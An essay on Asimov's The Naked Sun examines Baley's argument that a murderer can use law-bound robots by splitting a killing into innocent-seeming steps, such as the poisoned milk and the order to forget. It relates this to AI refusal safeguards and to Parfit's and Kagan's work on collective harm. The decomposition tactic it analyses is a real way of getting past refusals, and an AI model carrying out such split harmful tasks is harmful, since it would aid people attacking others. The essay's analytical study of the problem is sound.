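# Harm through divided innocent steps in Asimov's The Naked Sun

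## The Naked Sun, the Three Laws and the puzzle Baley faces

*The Naked Sun* (1957) is a science-fiction detective novel by Isaac Asimov about a murder on Solaria, a planet where robots do nearly all the work. The robots have a built-in prohibition on harming people, so the inhabitants do not consider them when looking for the murderer. The detective, Elijah Baley, comes to think this is a mistake. He argues that a murderer can use robots by splitting the killing into tasks that each look harmless to the robot performing them. This is divided harm, which comes from several steps that each look harmless to whoever performs or checks them. Companies that train AI models to refuse dangerous requests face the same problem, and so do criminal courts when someone commits a crime through helpers who do not know what they are helping with.

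*Astounding Science Fiction* serialized the novel from October to December 1956, and Doubleday published it as a book in 1957. It is the sequel to *The Caves of Steel*, in which Baley first works with a robot partner. Asimov disliked the stock plot in which robots destroy their makers, and he wrote in a 1983 introduction that robots had seemed to him "engineering devices with built-in safeguards".

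### The Three Laws

Those safeguards are the Three Laws of Robotics. Asimov and John W. Campbell, the editor of *Astounding*, started putting them into words in December 1940, and the story "Runaround" (1942) was the first to state them outright. In order of priority, and put more plainly than in the novel, they are:

1. A robot may not hurt a person, or let a person get hurt by failing to act.
2. A robot must do what people tell it to do, unless that would break the First Law.
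3. A robot must keep itself from being destroyed, unless that would break either of the other two laws.

In the fiction, manufacturers build these laws into every robot's positronic brain, the imaginary platinum-iridium device that does its thinking. A robot cannot choose whether to obey them, as a person might with a country's laws. Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, treated the robot stories as a thought experiment in engineering and explained what the ranking of the laws implies. Because the First Law outranks the Second, a robot cannot obey an order to injure a person. According to Clarke, the First Law also keeps a robot from serving as "a tool or accomplice in battery, murder". Most readers would understand the laws this way, as the Solarians do, but Baley eventually denies that the laws keep a robot from being used as a tool in such crimes.

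All three laws come into play in chapter 2, in a dispute over a car roof. Baley comes from an Earth whose people live in enclosed Cities, and open sky terrifies him. Riding across Solaria in a sealed car, he still wants to look out, and he orders his partner, the robot Daneel Olivaw, to lower the roof. Daneel refuses because he expects the sight to harm Baley, and the First Law overrides the order. Baley considers threatening Daneel with a blaster but realizes it would be useless, since self-preservation, the Third Law, ranks last. So he asks Daneel to put a routine question to the driver, a second robot behind a partition. When Daneel opens the line, Baley shouts an order to lower the roof, and the driver obeys.

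Both robots obey the same laws, but Daneel knew about Baley's fear, and nothing in the scene suggests that the driver did. Baley got what he wanted by giving his order to a robot with less information, a small and comic version of what the murderer on Solaria does.

When laws or harms conflict, the robot's brain turns them into opposing "potentials" and the robot acts on the stronger one. In chapter 8, for instance, Daneel backs up Baley's lie because exposing it would hurt Baley more than the lie hurts the official who hears it. Hannis Gruer, Solaria's head of security, explains in chapter 6 that a robot violates the First Law if it witnesses harm without having prevented it, and that this damages its brain to a degree that depends on the circumstances. In chapter 11, Klorissa Cantoro, who runs the planet's nursery, says a robot could perhaps remove an appendix to save a life, but would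 probably need major repairs afterwards.

Cantoro has also watched a three-year-old hold a dozen robots motionless by yelling, falsely, that they were hurting him. She says it takes a very advanced robot to understand that a child might lie about this. So the law is extremely strong, but the robot's belief about harm triggers it, and that belief can be wrong.

### Solaria

Solaria is one of fifty colonies called the Outer Worlds. Their inhabitants, the Spacers, descend from people who left Earth centuries earlier, and they look down on Earth. Solaria has twenty thousand people, a number the Solarians deliberately hold steady, and about two hundred million working robots. That makes ten thousand robots per person, though a comparison in chapter 10 with the slaves of ancient Sparta implies twice as many. Aurora, which has the next highest ratio, has fifty robots per person.

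Solarian robots are narrow specialists. When Baley wants to make a call, one robot leads him to the right room and another, waiting there, works the controls. Daneel explains that the robots could physically do many things, but their makers equip them mentally for one type of job. The robots communicate by radio, so a person who touches a contact patch on the wall gets a suitable one in under a minute without having to pick it. Solarians almost never interfere with how the robots do their work. These arrangements would make it easy for a murderer to divide a job among several robots.

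Each Solarian lives on a vast estate, alone or with a spouse, and meets other people only by "viewing", which means talking to a three-dimensional image so realistic that Baley at first mistakes it for the person. Being in the same room is "seeing", and Solarians find it disgusting. Gladia Delmarre, the murdered man's wife, steps naked out of a drying cabinet in front of Baley's image and cannot understand his embarrassment, because he was only viewing her. Anselmo Quemot, the planet's one sociologist, agrees out of curiosity to let Baley visit in person. He has a robot turn his chair to face away and tolerates the visit for a few minutes, until Baley happens to use the phrase "face to face". Quemot runs from the room, then cheerfully continues the conversation by projection from elsewhere in the house.

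Even married couples keep separate quarters and see each other on scheduled days. The nursery trains children out of wanting company, and by age ten a child can restrict himself to viewing for a week at a time.

Whoever clubbed the victim to death had to be within about four feet of him, but hardly anyone on Solaria could bear to be in the same room as another person.

### The people in the case

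Solaria has no police and had no violent crime for two centuries before this murder. Gruer sends for Baley, a plainclothes detective from New York, because he thinks someone who has lived among crowds must understand people better than Solarians do. Aurora helps arrange Baley's loan to Solaria and insists that Daneel go too. Daneel is a robot who looks exactly like a man, and even the Solarians, the best robot makers in the Outer Worlds, accept him as one. He is observant and tireless, but Baley keeps remembering a roboticist's remark that robots are logical but not reasonable. In both crimes, Daneel reasons correctly from a premise that Baley has begun to doubt.

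The dead man, Rikaine Delmarre, was a fetal engineer who ran the nursery. He volunteered for the job, which few Solarians do because they find it so unpleasant. Everyone describes him as strict in his habits and devoted to the planet's way of life. His wife Gladia is thirty-three, lonelier than she admits, and fascinated by Earth.

Jothan Leebig, a roboticist, first comes up in chapter 12, when Cantoro mentions him in passing as an odd genius who worked with Delmarre. The two men had been developing experimental robots that could discipline children without breaking down. She says Leebig loathes physical presence even more than Delmarre did. On Solarian assumptions, that makes him one of the people least capable of walking up to anyone with a club.

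### The death of Rikaine Delmarre

Delmarre died on one of his scheduled days for seeing his wife. As Gladia tells it in chapter 5, he came to her quarters, talked for a few minutes and went to a laboratory he kept there. Perhaps fifteen minutes later she heard him shout, in surprise or shock. She ran towards the sound but had to search for the laboratory because she had never been inside it. She found him dead, his skull crushed, and managed to summon a robot. When the household robots arrived, they found her unconscious beside the body.

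Gruer tells Baley that only Gladia could have killed her husband, but that she could not have done it either. Custom prevented anyone else from coming near him, yet there is no weapon. A household robot heard the cry, and Gladia's summons followed five minutes later, which left her very little time to carry a heavy object away and get back. Gruer supervised a thorough search by robots and found nothing. Leftover radiation in the disposal unit showed that it had destroyed nothing sizable for twenty-four hours. Nobody knows of a motive.

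Much of the other evidence was gone before anyone thought to look for it. The household robots had cleaned the room and prepared the body for cremation as a matter of routine, and the doctor viewed the corpse by projection.

They also found an extra robot in the laboratory. It did not belong to the staff, and none of the other robots recognised it. Its brain was ruined, and it could only repeat "You're going to kill me", which Baley and Gruer take to be Delmarre's last words. An expert judged it beyond repair, and the Solarians scrapped it.

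The robot may have witnessed the crime or even taken part in it. When Baley says in chapter 6 that a robot was at the scene, Daneel corrects him: "Had it been there, the crime would not have been committed." Gruer agrees at once. Baley goes along with them and supposes that the robot was in the next room, heard the threat and came too late. They have no physical evidence for this and infer the robot's position from the First Law alone.

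Baley's one better question is whether a household robot could have carried the weapon away without knowing what it was. Gruer answers that none of the robots removed or even touched anything in the room. When Baley points out that they removed the body, Gruer concedes this but says it "scarcely counts".

### The poisoning of Hannis Gruer

The second crime happens in front of Baley, at the end of the same conversation. Gruer is eating dinner at home and talking to Baley by projection. He has just got Daneel out of the room on a pretext and confided that Delmarre was investigating a conspiracy that endangers the human race. He drinks from a glass that a robot filled earlier, clutches his throat, whispers that it burns, and collapses.

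Daneel has Gruer's robots search the house and grounds for any human. They find no one and no trace of a recent visitor. Gladia, the only suspect in the first case, is at home more than a thousand miles away. Gruer survives the night because he threw up much of the poison.

The serving robot, left limping and lisping by the sight of its master's collapse, tells Baley that it poured plain water from the tap. Gruer disliked his water too cold, so the robots had a standing order to draw it an hour before meals. The tap purifies the water, which makes poison in the supply very unlikely. The remaining possibility is that the poison was added to the pitcher while it stood for an hour in a house with nobody in it but robots. Baley wants the pitcher tested, but the doctor assumes the robots have already washed it.

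The search puzzles Daneel further, because he reasons that someone must have been there to put the poison in. Perhaps, he thinks, the poisoner came earlier in the day. Gladia makes the same assumption but concludes that since nobody was there, maybe it wasn't poison. Gruer's deputy, Corwin Attlebish, also prefers to blame some ailment of old age, although Baley watched Gruer drink and fall. Only Baley thinks the empty house makes things clearer. He tells Gladia that he knows how the poisoner did it, and that anyone on Solaria could have done it without setting foot on the estate (chapter 8).

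### Why nobody suspects the robots

The Solarians have a reason for all this, which Quemot gives in chapter 10 when he compares his planet to Sparta. There, a small class of citizens lived off a much larger population of slaves and had to become an army because it feared revolt. Solaria's slaves, he says, are machines, which "cannot revolt and need not be feared", so the Solarians can live in leisure without becoming soldiers.

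The First Law makes that true. A Solarian lives among dozens of machines far stronger than he is, eats what they serve and sleeps while they watch, with no human neighbour in reach and no police to call. (The temporary house that the Solarians built for Baley alone has about fifty robots.) If a robot could have a part in a killing, nobody on the planet would be safe in his own home. To suspect one, a Solarian would have to question the First Law, which makes his ordinary life bearable.

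The question usually doesn't come up, because Solarians do not think of robots as present in the way people are. When Gladia tells Baley that she and her husband were the only ones in the laboratory, she is not hiding the ruined robot. As Daneel points out, Baley had asked whether anyone else was there, and a robot is not "anybody else". Baley agrees, since a suspect on Earth would hardly mention the table in answer to the same question. Solarian law admits the evidence of robots, so they can be witnesses, but no one suspects them or the jobs they do in the course of their duties, such as drawing water or clearing away a body.

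Baley never doubts that the First Law binds the robots, and he does not think they have turned on their masters. He disputes the inference from "no robot would harm a person" to "no robot was involved", which fails if a robot can refuse only the harm it knows about.

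## Baley's argument that robots can commit murder

Baley makes his case to the roboticist Jothan Leebig in an interview by viewing that runs from the end of chapter 13 into chapter 14. He admits that he knows next to nothing about robots, but he has a theory of how a person could use them to kill, and he wants an expert to tell him whether it is possible.

### The car roof and the missing words

Baley begins with his ride in the closed car. He asked for the roof to come down, the robots obeyed at once, and he nearly collapsed before it closed again. He suggests that the robots harmed him by obeying.

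Leebig snaps that the robots opened the roof on Baley's order. Baley answers that the Second Law forbids a robot to obey an order that conflicts with the First, so the robots should have ignored him if opening the roof harmed him. Leebig calls this nonsense because the robots did not know it would harm him, which is the admission Baley wanted.

Leebig cannot consistently hold that the open roof harmed Baley, that the robots were working properly, and that a properly working robot never harms anyone. Baley had asked for the roof to be opened and came away uninjured, but robots in the novel treat distress as harm, which is why Daneel had refused the same request. Leebig is also unlikely to call the robots faulty, so he qualifies the law, and Baley states the qualification. Under this restated First Law, a robot may do nothing that "to its knowledge" will harm a human being, and may not "knowingly"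 let one come to harm through inaction.

Baley has stronger evidence than this, but he cannot use it. Daneel's refusal and the driver's obedience on the same ride come close to a controlled experiment on how a robot's knowledge affects the way it applies the First Law. But Leebig believes Daneel is a man from Aurora, so Baley tells him only about the robots that obeyed.

Leebig says that roboticists understand this already. Baley replies that ordinary people don't, or they would realize that robots could commit murder. Clarke describes the complaint more harshly, as a charge that roboticists have committed a fraud on mankind by leaving key words out of the law. "Fraud" seems too strong to me if it means that the makers held back a better product, since nobody could build a robot that avoids harm it has no means of foreseeing. Still, the short wording sounds like a guarantee that robots will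 not harm people, and the Solarians have arranged their lives around that guarantee.

The restated First Law is slightly imprecise, because robots also respond to harm they only suspect. The robots that a three-year-old held motionless stopped even though there was no harm for them to know about. Baley also expects a robot to question an order, and perhaps refuse it, when it can't tell whether someone will get hurt. A planner, the person who arranges the steps and knows their combined result, therefore has to keep a robot from suspecting harm as well as from knowing about it.

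### The glass of milk

The driver's ignorance was an unpleasant piece of luck for Baley. A murderer would have to create such ignorance deliberately. Baley gets Leebig to agree that a robot will perform an innocent task if ordered to, and that a second robot will perform another. He then asks what happens if the two tasks, each completely innocent by itself, together amount to murder.

In Baley's example, a man orders a robot to add a little liquid to a glass of milk in a certain place. He tells the robot that the liquid is harmless, that he only wants to learn its effect on milk, and that the mixture will be thrown away afterwards. He also orders the robot to forget what it has done. A second robot, which poured the milk and knows nothing about the liquid, serves the milk to someone, who dies.

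Each part of the man's short order serves a purpose. Calling the liquid harmless answers the mixing robot's most obvious question, but this assurance would be weak by itself. Baley thinks a robot ordered both to add a mysterious liquid to milk and to offer the milk to someone would have to ask what the liquid was and whether it could hurt a person. Even if the man swore it was safe, the robot might hesitate and refuse to serve the milk.

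The promise to pour the mixture away avoids that difficulty. If nobody will drink the liquid, the robot no longer needs to decide whether it is poison. As Baley puts it, the First Law is not involved. The man's supposed curiosity about milk also helps, because it explains why anyone would want to spoil a glass of it.

The order to forget matters only after the robot has mixed the liquid into the milk, when it keeps the robot from preventing or exposing the murder. A robot that remembered the liquid and saw someone about to drink the milk would have to step in, because the First Law also forbids harm through inaction. It might even learn of the danger from a distance, since Solarian robots talk to each other by radio. If it learned of the death later, the knowledge could damage its brain, and the damage would be a clue. An investigator could also ask the robot what it had done.

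It is odd that such an order works, because obedience ranks below the protection of human life, and obeying the order erases the memory that would have led the robot to protect someone. Clarke found a cruder weakness of this sort in another Asimov story, in which a robot must not move, speak or hear until someone says its name. Clarke pointed out that if the laws don't operate while a robot waits, an attacker could get past a robot guard by ordering it to wait.

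No one lies to the serving robot. It poured the milk itself, so it has good reason to think the glass contains milk, and serving drinks is presumably part of its routine. The planner may not need to speak to it at all, because in Baley's example one order to another robot is enough, and the household carries out the remaining steps.

A single robot doing both tasks would know that the glass contained an unidentified liquid and that a person was about to drink from it. Neither fact is remarkable on its own. When two robots share the work, only the planner knows both. The planner has to divide the knowledge, and using two robots is a convenient way to do it. In principle, one robot might be enough if the planner made it forget the liquid before it served the milk, and nothing Baley says rules this out.

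Asimov had already described a two-step harm in "Little Lost Robot" (1947), where officials obtain robots that may not injure people but have no duty to rescue them. Such a robot could drop a heavy weight towards a person, knowing that it was quick and strong enough to catch it in time. Once the weight was falling, the robot would be free to do nothing. The ordinary First Law prevents this because it would force the robot to catch the weight. The law doesn't prevent the milk poisoning because, unlike the robot with the weight, neither robot handling the milk knows what is going on.

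### The argument in steps

Baley never sets his argument out formally, but it comes to this:

1. A robot carries out a human order unless it knows or suspects that doing so will harm someone.
2. Some killings consist of tasks that each look harmless to a robot that knows only its own task.
3. A planner can arrange for each robot to know only its own task.
4. Each robot will therefore carry out its task.
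5. So a person can kill by means of robots, and none of those robots breaks the restated First Law.

The car and the Second Law support the first premise, and the milk supports the next two. The conclusion is only about what is possible, so it would still be true if most attempts failed because the robots asked awkward questions, as long as one attempt could succeed. To solve an actual crime, Baley also needs to believe that somebody did this.

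### Leebig's replies

When the man in the example dies, Leebig cries out "No!" Baley asks why not, since both actions are innocent in themselves. Leebig says the murderer would be the man who gave the order. Baley says that is true if Leebig wants to be philosophical, but that the robots would be the immediate murderers, the instruments of the crime.

Leebig has the stronger argument about blame. People usually reserve the word "murder" for an intentional killing, and neither robot intends to kill. Baley therefore exaggerates when he says robots can commit murder, and the conclusion above is safer because it makes the planner the killer. But Leebig's reply refutes none of Baley's premises. The Solarian who drinks the milk still dies, and Leebig has only said who is guilty of a killing he had just insisted could not happen.

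Leebig says that no man would give such orders. Baley answers that a man has, and cites the attack on Gruer. He challenges Leebig to explain how else the poison could have reached Gruer, who was the only human on his estate. Leebig says that he is not a detective and has no theories.

This is a good answer, but weaker than Baley makes it sound. He has no direct evidence that anyone gave a robot such an order. He infers it because he can't think of another explanation, and the inference is only as reliable as the search that found nobody else on the estate. He also uses the theory to explain the poisoning, then uses the poisoning to show that people act as the theory requires, which is a little awkward. I wouldn't call this circular, because the poisoning did happen and needs some explanation. In any case, Leebig's reply is about what people are willing to do. If he were right, robots could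 still be used for murder, but nobody would have tried it.

Baley then asks Leebig directly, as the expert, whether two robots might perform two innocent actions that together result in murder. Leebig says yes, so quietly that Baley can barely hear him. The admission carries some weight because Leebig understands robots far better than Baley does and has good reason to say no, since in chapter 17 Baley accuses him of being behind the crimes.

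At the start of chapter 14, Leebig tries to take back part of his admission. He says such a murder is possible "theoretically", but the orders would have to be very clever. Baley agrees immediately. He says his own wording was only an example from an ignorant Earthman, and a Solarian would do much better.

This reply limits the argument more than any of Leebig's others. The third premise now applies only to a planner who understands robots well enough to anticipate their questions. Baley's milk order might well fail as it stands. A careful robot could offer to pour the mixture away itself, and the planner would need a convincing reason to leave the glass full. A suspicious robot might also refuse to forget the conversation. The method therefore takes skill, and a bungled attempt could expose the planner. But Solarians are the best robot makers in the Outer Worlds, so the need for skill should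 not reassure them much. This requirement also helps Baley, who can now look for a murderer with an unusual talent for giving orders to robots.

In his last reply, Leebig says that if a person can manipulate a robot into doing harm, roboticists must extend the powers of the positronic brain. They can't make human beings better, he says, so they will make robots more foolproof. He says Solarian robots are already more capable and less harmful than those of a century ago, and he expects further improvement over the next century. Baley interrupts without answering this and asks whether Leebig is the only roboticist on Solaria.

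Leebig's reply therefore goes unrefuted, but it is a promise about robots that nobody has built yet, and he concedes the argument for the two hundred million already at work. His examples of progress, positronic brains inside the controls of machines and robots with interchangeable limbs, also do not address the problem. A brain inside a control panel would probably know less about the rest of the household than a robot that walks around in it, and new arms would not tell a robot what had gone into the milk. Whether a different improvement would help depends on whether it let robots combine what each of them knows.

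### How later writers took the argument

The two parts of Clarke's article appear to conflict on this point. In the first, from December 1993, Clarke states that the First Law keeps robots from serving as tools or accomplices in murder. In the second, from January 1994, he observes that people can still die through the actions of robots even if no single robot can harm anyone, and gives the milk case as an example. He doesn't mention the earlier statement. The two statements are consistent only if the first means that a robot can't be a *knowing* tool or accomplice.

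Clarke retells the milk case as an event in a story, with a human who gives orders to both robots. In the novel the case is hypothetical, and Baley mentions no order to the serving robot. This small change makes the crime look harder to arrange than it is, because the planner in Baley's example can rely on a servant's ordinary routine.

He discusses this case alongside two others when considering what robots can perceive and understand. In one, a robot without first aid training moves an accident victim and breaks the person's spine. In the other, from Asimov's story "Lenny" (1958), a robot with a defective mind brushes aside a man's arm during a pretended attack and breaks it, because it could not know the bone would break. In all three cases the robots cause harm unknowingly, so they obey the restated First Law.

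These cases are grouped together but differ in an important way. First-aid training would permanently correct the robot that moved the accident victim, because nobody was trying to keep it ignorant. The mixing robot faces a person who chooses what to tell it and can change the story if robots stop believing the old one. If the robot learned to recognize every known poison, the planner might look for two harmless liquids that become poisonous together. Clarke concludes that no set of rules can reliably constrain robots. That goes well beyond the milk case, which shows that one rule fails against a capable planner who controls what each robot knows.

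*Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) also briefly mentions *The Naked Sun*, as a book about how groups with different ethics manipulate the laws. This is broadly true of the plot, but it misses how the manipulation works. The planner manipulates what the robots believe and leaves the laws unchanged. Even a robot with impeccable ethics would pour the liquid into the milk if it believed what the man told it.

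Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, states the point more accurately. He accepts that robots may break the laws unknowingly, and that a criminal can divide a violation among several robots so that none can tell it is taking part. He lists this with other weaknesses, such as robots being mistaken about who is human and conflicts between the laws. He proposes giving an AI system numerical values for outcomes instead of rules like Asimov's.

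Hibbard illustrates this with a robot that sees a hitman aiming at a victim. Each possible outcome has a value, from 0 if both men are shot dead to 1 if neither is shot. The robot multiplies each value by the probability of that outcome and adds the results. With Hibbard's numbers, shooting at the hitman scores 0.764 and doing nothing scores 0.36, so the robot shoots. This method resolves a conflict that the First Law can't, since the robot would violate that law either by shooting or by standing by.

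The hitman is in plain view, however, and the poison in the milk is not. In Hibbard's mathematics, the value of an action *a* is

$$v(ha) = \sum_{o} \rho(o \mid ha)\, v(hao)$$

Here *h* is the system's history of actions and observations, *o* is a possible next observation, and *ρ* is the probability the system assigns to that observation. The value comes from the system's own history and estimates. A planner who lies to the robot changes its estimates, and one who makes it forget removes part of *h*.

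The values a robot assigns to outcomes would still make some difference. Suppose that a robot gives a value of 1 to obeying an order when nobody gets hurt, 0.99 to refusing when nobody gets hurt, and 0 to a death. If it thinks that obeying will kill someone with probability *p*, then obeying is worth 1 − *p*, and it should refuse whenever *p* is above one in a hundred. A small suspicion of harm is therefore enough to make this robot refuse, and the planner has to tell a story good enough to push *p* below the threshold. Lowering the threshold makes that harder, but it also makes the robot refuse more of its ordinary work, because nobody can be certain that even a glass of milk is safe.

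Hibbard's book describes a system that might catch the murderer in Baley's argument. He imagines a company that supplies everyone with an electronic companion connected to one central AI, which builds a detailed model of the whole society. If a system like that ran the robots in a Solarian house, the robot with the liquid and the robot with the tray would share a memory, and the murderer would have to deceive both at once. Hibbard presents the system as a warning, because its owners could not understand it well enough to control it.

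## What it means for a step to be innocent

Baley says that each robot's task is innocent in itself, which can mean three things. A step may be harmless as a kind of act, as pouring milk usually is. It may be harmless in its actual effect, leaving nobody worse off. Or it may be harmless as far as the actor knows.

A step can be a harmless kind of act, and seem harmless to the one taking it, yet still do harm. On Baley's car ride, the driver lowered the roof without knowing of any danger, and Baley nearly collapsed. The robots that stood still for the yelling three-year-old made the opposite mistake, since they believed they were hurting someone when they weren't.

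The first sense depends on how someone describes the act. The same movement of the mixing robot's arm can be described as "adding a liquid to milk," which is a harmless kind of act, or as "poisoning a drink," which is not. A robot can only sort its acts by the descriptions available to it, so a planner who controls what the robot knows has a lot of control over what kind of act it thinks it is performing.

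### The milk case as a table

Each of the two steps in the milk case could have gone differently. The first robot might not have added the liquid, and someone might have poured the milk away, as the man promised. If the liquid is poisonous, there are four possible outcomes:

| | Milk served | Milk poured away |
|---|---|---|
| Liquid added | The drinker dies | Nobody is hurt |
| No liquid added | Nobody is hurt | Nobody is hurt |

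The drinker dies only if the liquid is added to the milk and the milk is then served. Given either step, the other makes the difference between life and death. Each step is innocent as a kind of act, and as far as the robot performing it knows, but not in its effect. Both were deadly in the circumstances, though Baley's phrase makes the murder sound like a paradox in which two harmless acts add up to a death.

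Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, compares what happens if a person acts with what happens if he doesn't. By that test, each robot's step has a whole death as its consequence, and so does the planner's order. Parfit's rescue example shows the problem with assigning each robot half a death instead. Suppose that four people can save a hundred lives together, but only if all four take part, and that one of them could instead save fifty other people alone. If he counts only his share of the joint rescue, joining saves twenty-five lives, so he should leave. But then fifty more people die than if he had joined.

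Dividing a murder among more robots doesn't make each step matter less. If the murder needed ten steps, there would be 1,024 possible combinations of steps done and not done, and the victim would die only if all ten were done. But given the other nine, each step would still decide whether the victim died. With more robots, each one would have to find out more to see that its own step would lead to a death.

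### Parfit's harmless torturers

In the milk case, anyone who knew all the facts could see that both steps were harmful. Parfit also describes a case in which every step seems harmless even to people who know everything. A thousand torturers have a thousand victims, who are already in mild pain at the start of each day. In what Parfit calls the Bad Old Days, each torturer turned the switch on one victim's instrument a thousand times. No single turn made a noticeable difference, but by the end the victim was in severe pain. Now each torturer instead presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand instruments. Each victim's switch is still turned a thousand times, so the victims suffer just as much, but no torturer makes anyone's pain perceptibly worse.

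Parfit thinks each torturer still acts just as wrongly as before. His principle is that an act which harms nobody can still be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people. He first applies it to two gunmen who shoot a man at the same moment, when either bullet alone would have killed him. Given that one gunman fires, the other's shot changes nothing, so neither man would have done wrong if only the effects of single acts mattered.

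This short version has no condition about knowledge, but the longer version that Parfit applies to the torturers does. Under the longer version, a torturer acts wrongly only if he knows the relevant facts and believes that enough of the others will press their buttons too.

An example about helping shows why it matters what people know. A thousand people each pour a pint of water into a cart, which will carry it to a thousand wounded men suffering from thirst. The cart is then full, and if a latecomer adds his pint, one pint will run down a drain. Once he has added it, the men would have had just as much to drink if any one person had withheld his pint, so the effects no longer distinguish the latecomer from the rest. Parfit concludes that we have to look at what each person knew or had reason to believe. The thousand had good reason to think their water would help, while the latecomer could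 see that the cart was full.

The principle therefore can't guide Baley's robots. The mixing robot expects someone to pour the milk away, and the serving robot has never heard of the liquid, so neither has any reason to think its act belongs to a harmful set, though an observer who knew the whole plan could say so. The principle was also meant for acts that seem to make no difference, whereas here the harm requires both robots' acts. A better moral principle would not give the robots the information they need.

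### Kagan's reply, and some answers to it

Parfit believes that pain can get worse without the sufferer noticing, so he could have explained the torturers' wrongdoing more simply, by saying that each of them adds a tiny, unnoticed amount to a thousand people's pain. He hesitated to rely on this because of a case he calls the Single Torturer. Only one torturer turns up for work, on a day when natural causes have already put the victims in about as much pain as five hundred turns would. He presses his button once. Many people think he does nothing wrong, although his press has the same effect as one torturer's press on an ordinary day.

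In *What We Together Do*, an unfinished draft, Parfit (1988) drops his earlier appeal to groups. He imagines a torturer's nephew who gets a turn on the machines during a holiday and hears that lightning has half-primed them. Parfit asks how it could matter whether lightning or other torturers had done this, when the victims feel the same either way. He thinks the nephew acts wrongly, as the torturers do, because each of them causes a large total amount of suffering, spread thinly over many people.

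Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, also wants to judge each act by its own effects, but he finds unnoticed pain hard to believe in. He argues instead that the torturers' case is impossible as described. In his version, a thousand people control one switch each on a machine attached to a single victim. With no switches on, the victim says he is not in pain. If no single switch changes how he feels, he must give the same answer with one switch on, with two, and so on up to a thousand. But with a thousand switches on he is in agony and says so. His answer must have changed somewhere, so at least one switch made a difference he could feel.

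None of the thousand knows whether his own switch will be one that matters, so each takes a risk. Suppose that *n* people act and that one of their acts triggers a total harm of *B*, while the acts together bring benefits of *g*, shared equally among them. If each person has an equal chance of triggering the harm, the expected value of one act is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{g}{n} - B\right) + \frac{n-1}{n}\cdot\frac{g}{n} = \frac{g - B}{n}$$

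The expected value of a step is negative whenever the total harm exceeds the total benefit. In Kagan's example, a butcher orders chickens in crates of 25. A shopper who buys one chicken has only a 1 in 25 chance of triggering another order, but that order causes 25 more chickens to suffer. On average, each purchase causes one more chicken to suffer.

One objection to the argument about the switches is that a change in the victim's answers proves only that two neighboring states differ, not that he can feel the difference. Kagan replies that the answers are spontaneous reports of how the victim feels, so a difference in the reports is evidence of a difference in feeling. He adds that the victim might miss the difference when comparing two neighboring states directly, but notice it when comparing each of them with no current.

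He also concedes that the difference might be very slight. With one more switch on, the victim might report mild discomfort eleven times in a hundred instead of ten. This weakens his case, because the victim would then usually give the same answer in both states, and a critic can attribute the extra reports to random variation in how he describes the same feeling. Nefsky replied to Kagan in 2011 and has continued to defend the problem of collective harm. *Difference‐Making Under Metaphysical Indeterminacy* goes further, arguing that some collective harms have no sharp threshold and that there may be no fact of the matter about whether one contribution plays any causal role. On Kagan's side, *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013) argues that either many contributions make small differences or a few make large ones, and that the expected harm is much the same in both cases.

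Another response is to accept that there are thresholds but question the odds of triggering one. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argues that appeals to expected consequences fail to solve the problem. Kagan himself allows one exception. If a shopper somehow knows that exactly 66 other people will buy a chicken that day, the 67th purchase triggers nothing and its expected harm is zero.

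A murderer could arrange this exception deliberately. Suppose a thousand drops of some liquid will kill a person, nine hundred are harmless, and the murderer has 1,100 robots add one drop each. Every robot could know what the liquid is and how many others are helping, and could still say correctly that the result would be the same without its drop. Kagan's calculation gives it no reason to refuse, but Parfit's original principle does, which seems a good reason not to give up that principle altogether. But a robot bound by the First Law would not need Parfit's principle, because the law also forbids harm through inaction. Even if the robot thought its drop made no difference, it would know that someone was about to be poisoned and would have to intervene, so the murderer would still have to hide something from it.

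Spiekermann (2014) argues in *Small Impacts and Imperceptible Effects* that people who contribute to such harms act wrongly because they ignore the risk that their act, combined with other people's, will have a perceptible effect. This fits the torturers well, but the robot that serves the milk isn't ignoring a risk, because it doesn't know there is one.

### Duties based on facts and duties based on evidence

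Whether the serving robot did what it ought to have done depends on whether duty follows from the facts or from the actor's evidence. Jackson (1991) gave the best-known example in *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection*. Jill, a doctor, has to choose a drug for John, who has a minor but troublesome skin complaint. Drug A will relieve it without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure him and the other will kill him, but she can't tell which is which.

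If duty depends on the facts, Jill ought to prescribe whichever of B and C is the cure. She can be certain that A is not the best drug for John. But prescribing anything else would be reckless, and most people conclude that she ought to prescribe A.

Parfit gives a numerical example of the same kind. Floodwater has trapped ten miners together in one of two shafts, and each shaft is equally likely. Closing the first gate saves all ten if they are in one shaft and none if they are in the other, and closing the second does the reverse. Closing a third gate saves nine in either case. Closing either of the first two saves five people on average, so closing the third is the right choice, even though everyone knows in advance that closing one of the others would save an extra life.

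Jill knows that she lacks information, but *Objectivism and Perspectivism about the Epistemic Ought* (McHugh and Way 2017) describes a doctor who doesn't. All her evidence indicates that drug A is the cure and drug B is deadly, when the reverse is true. Philosophers who say she ought to prescribe B are *objectivists*, and those who say she ought to prescribe A are *perspectivists*. Baley's serving robot is like this second doctor, because everything it has seen indicates that the glass contains milk. A robot holding an unidentified liquid is more like Jill, because it can recognize its ignorance and choose a safer option, such as asking a question or refusing.

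The First Law, in its usual wording, is a fact-based duty. A robot that serves poison injures someone whether or not it knows about the poison. The restated First Law is an evidence-based duty, because it depends on what the robot knows. In the milk case, both robots break the original law, but neither breaks the restated one.

Objectivists can point to how people talk about advice. If someone who knew about the poison shouted at the robot to stop, he would seem to be telling it what it already ought to do, not creating a new duty. Perspectivists answer that nobody can follow a duty that depends on unknown facts. Fox points out that a demanding idea of what it is to follow a duty easily rules out objectivism, but makes it harder to show that every duty has to meet that demand. Evidence-based duties can also be hard to follow. Feldman doubts that utilitarians make their theory any more practical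 by telling people to maximize expected utility instead of actual utility.

Parfit keeps both kinds of duty and gives them different work. The fact-based kind describes the ideal, and the evidence-based kind is for making decisions and assigning blame. In the fact-based sense, he says, Hitler's parents acted wrongly in having a child, although no one could blame them for it. This division suits Asimov's laws well. Solarians want the fact-based First Law, because a person who drinks poison dies whatever the robot knew, but their machines can act only on evidence. (The machines seem to feel the difference too, since harms they could not have foreseen can still damage their brains.)

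### When not knowing stops being an excuse

An evidence-based duty is stricter than Baley's wording. Parfit defines it by what a person has reason to believe, and adds that unreasonable beliefs cannot justify an act. Baley's phrase "to its knowledge" would excuse a robot that never wondered about the liquid, however strange the order was, but Parfit's definition would not. Criminal courts similarly refuse to excuse people who deliberately avoid finding out.

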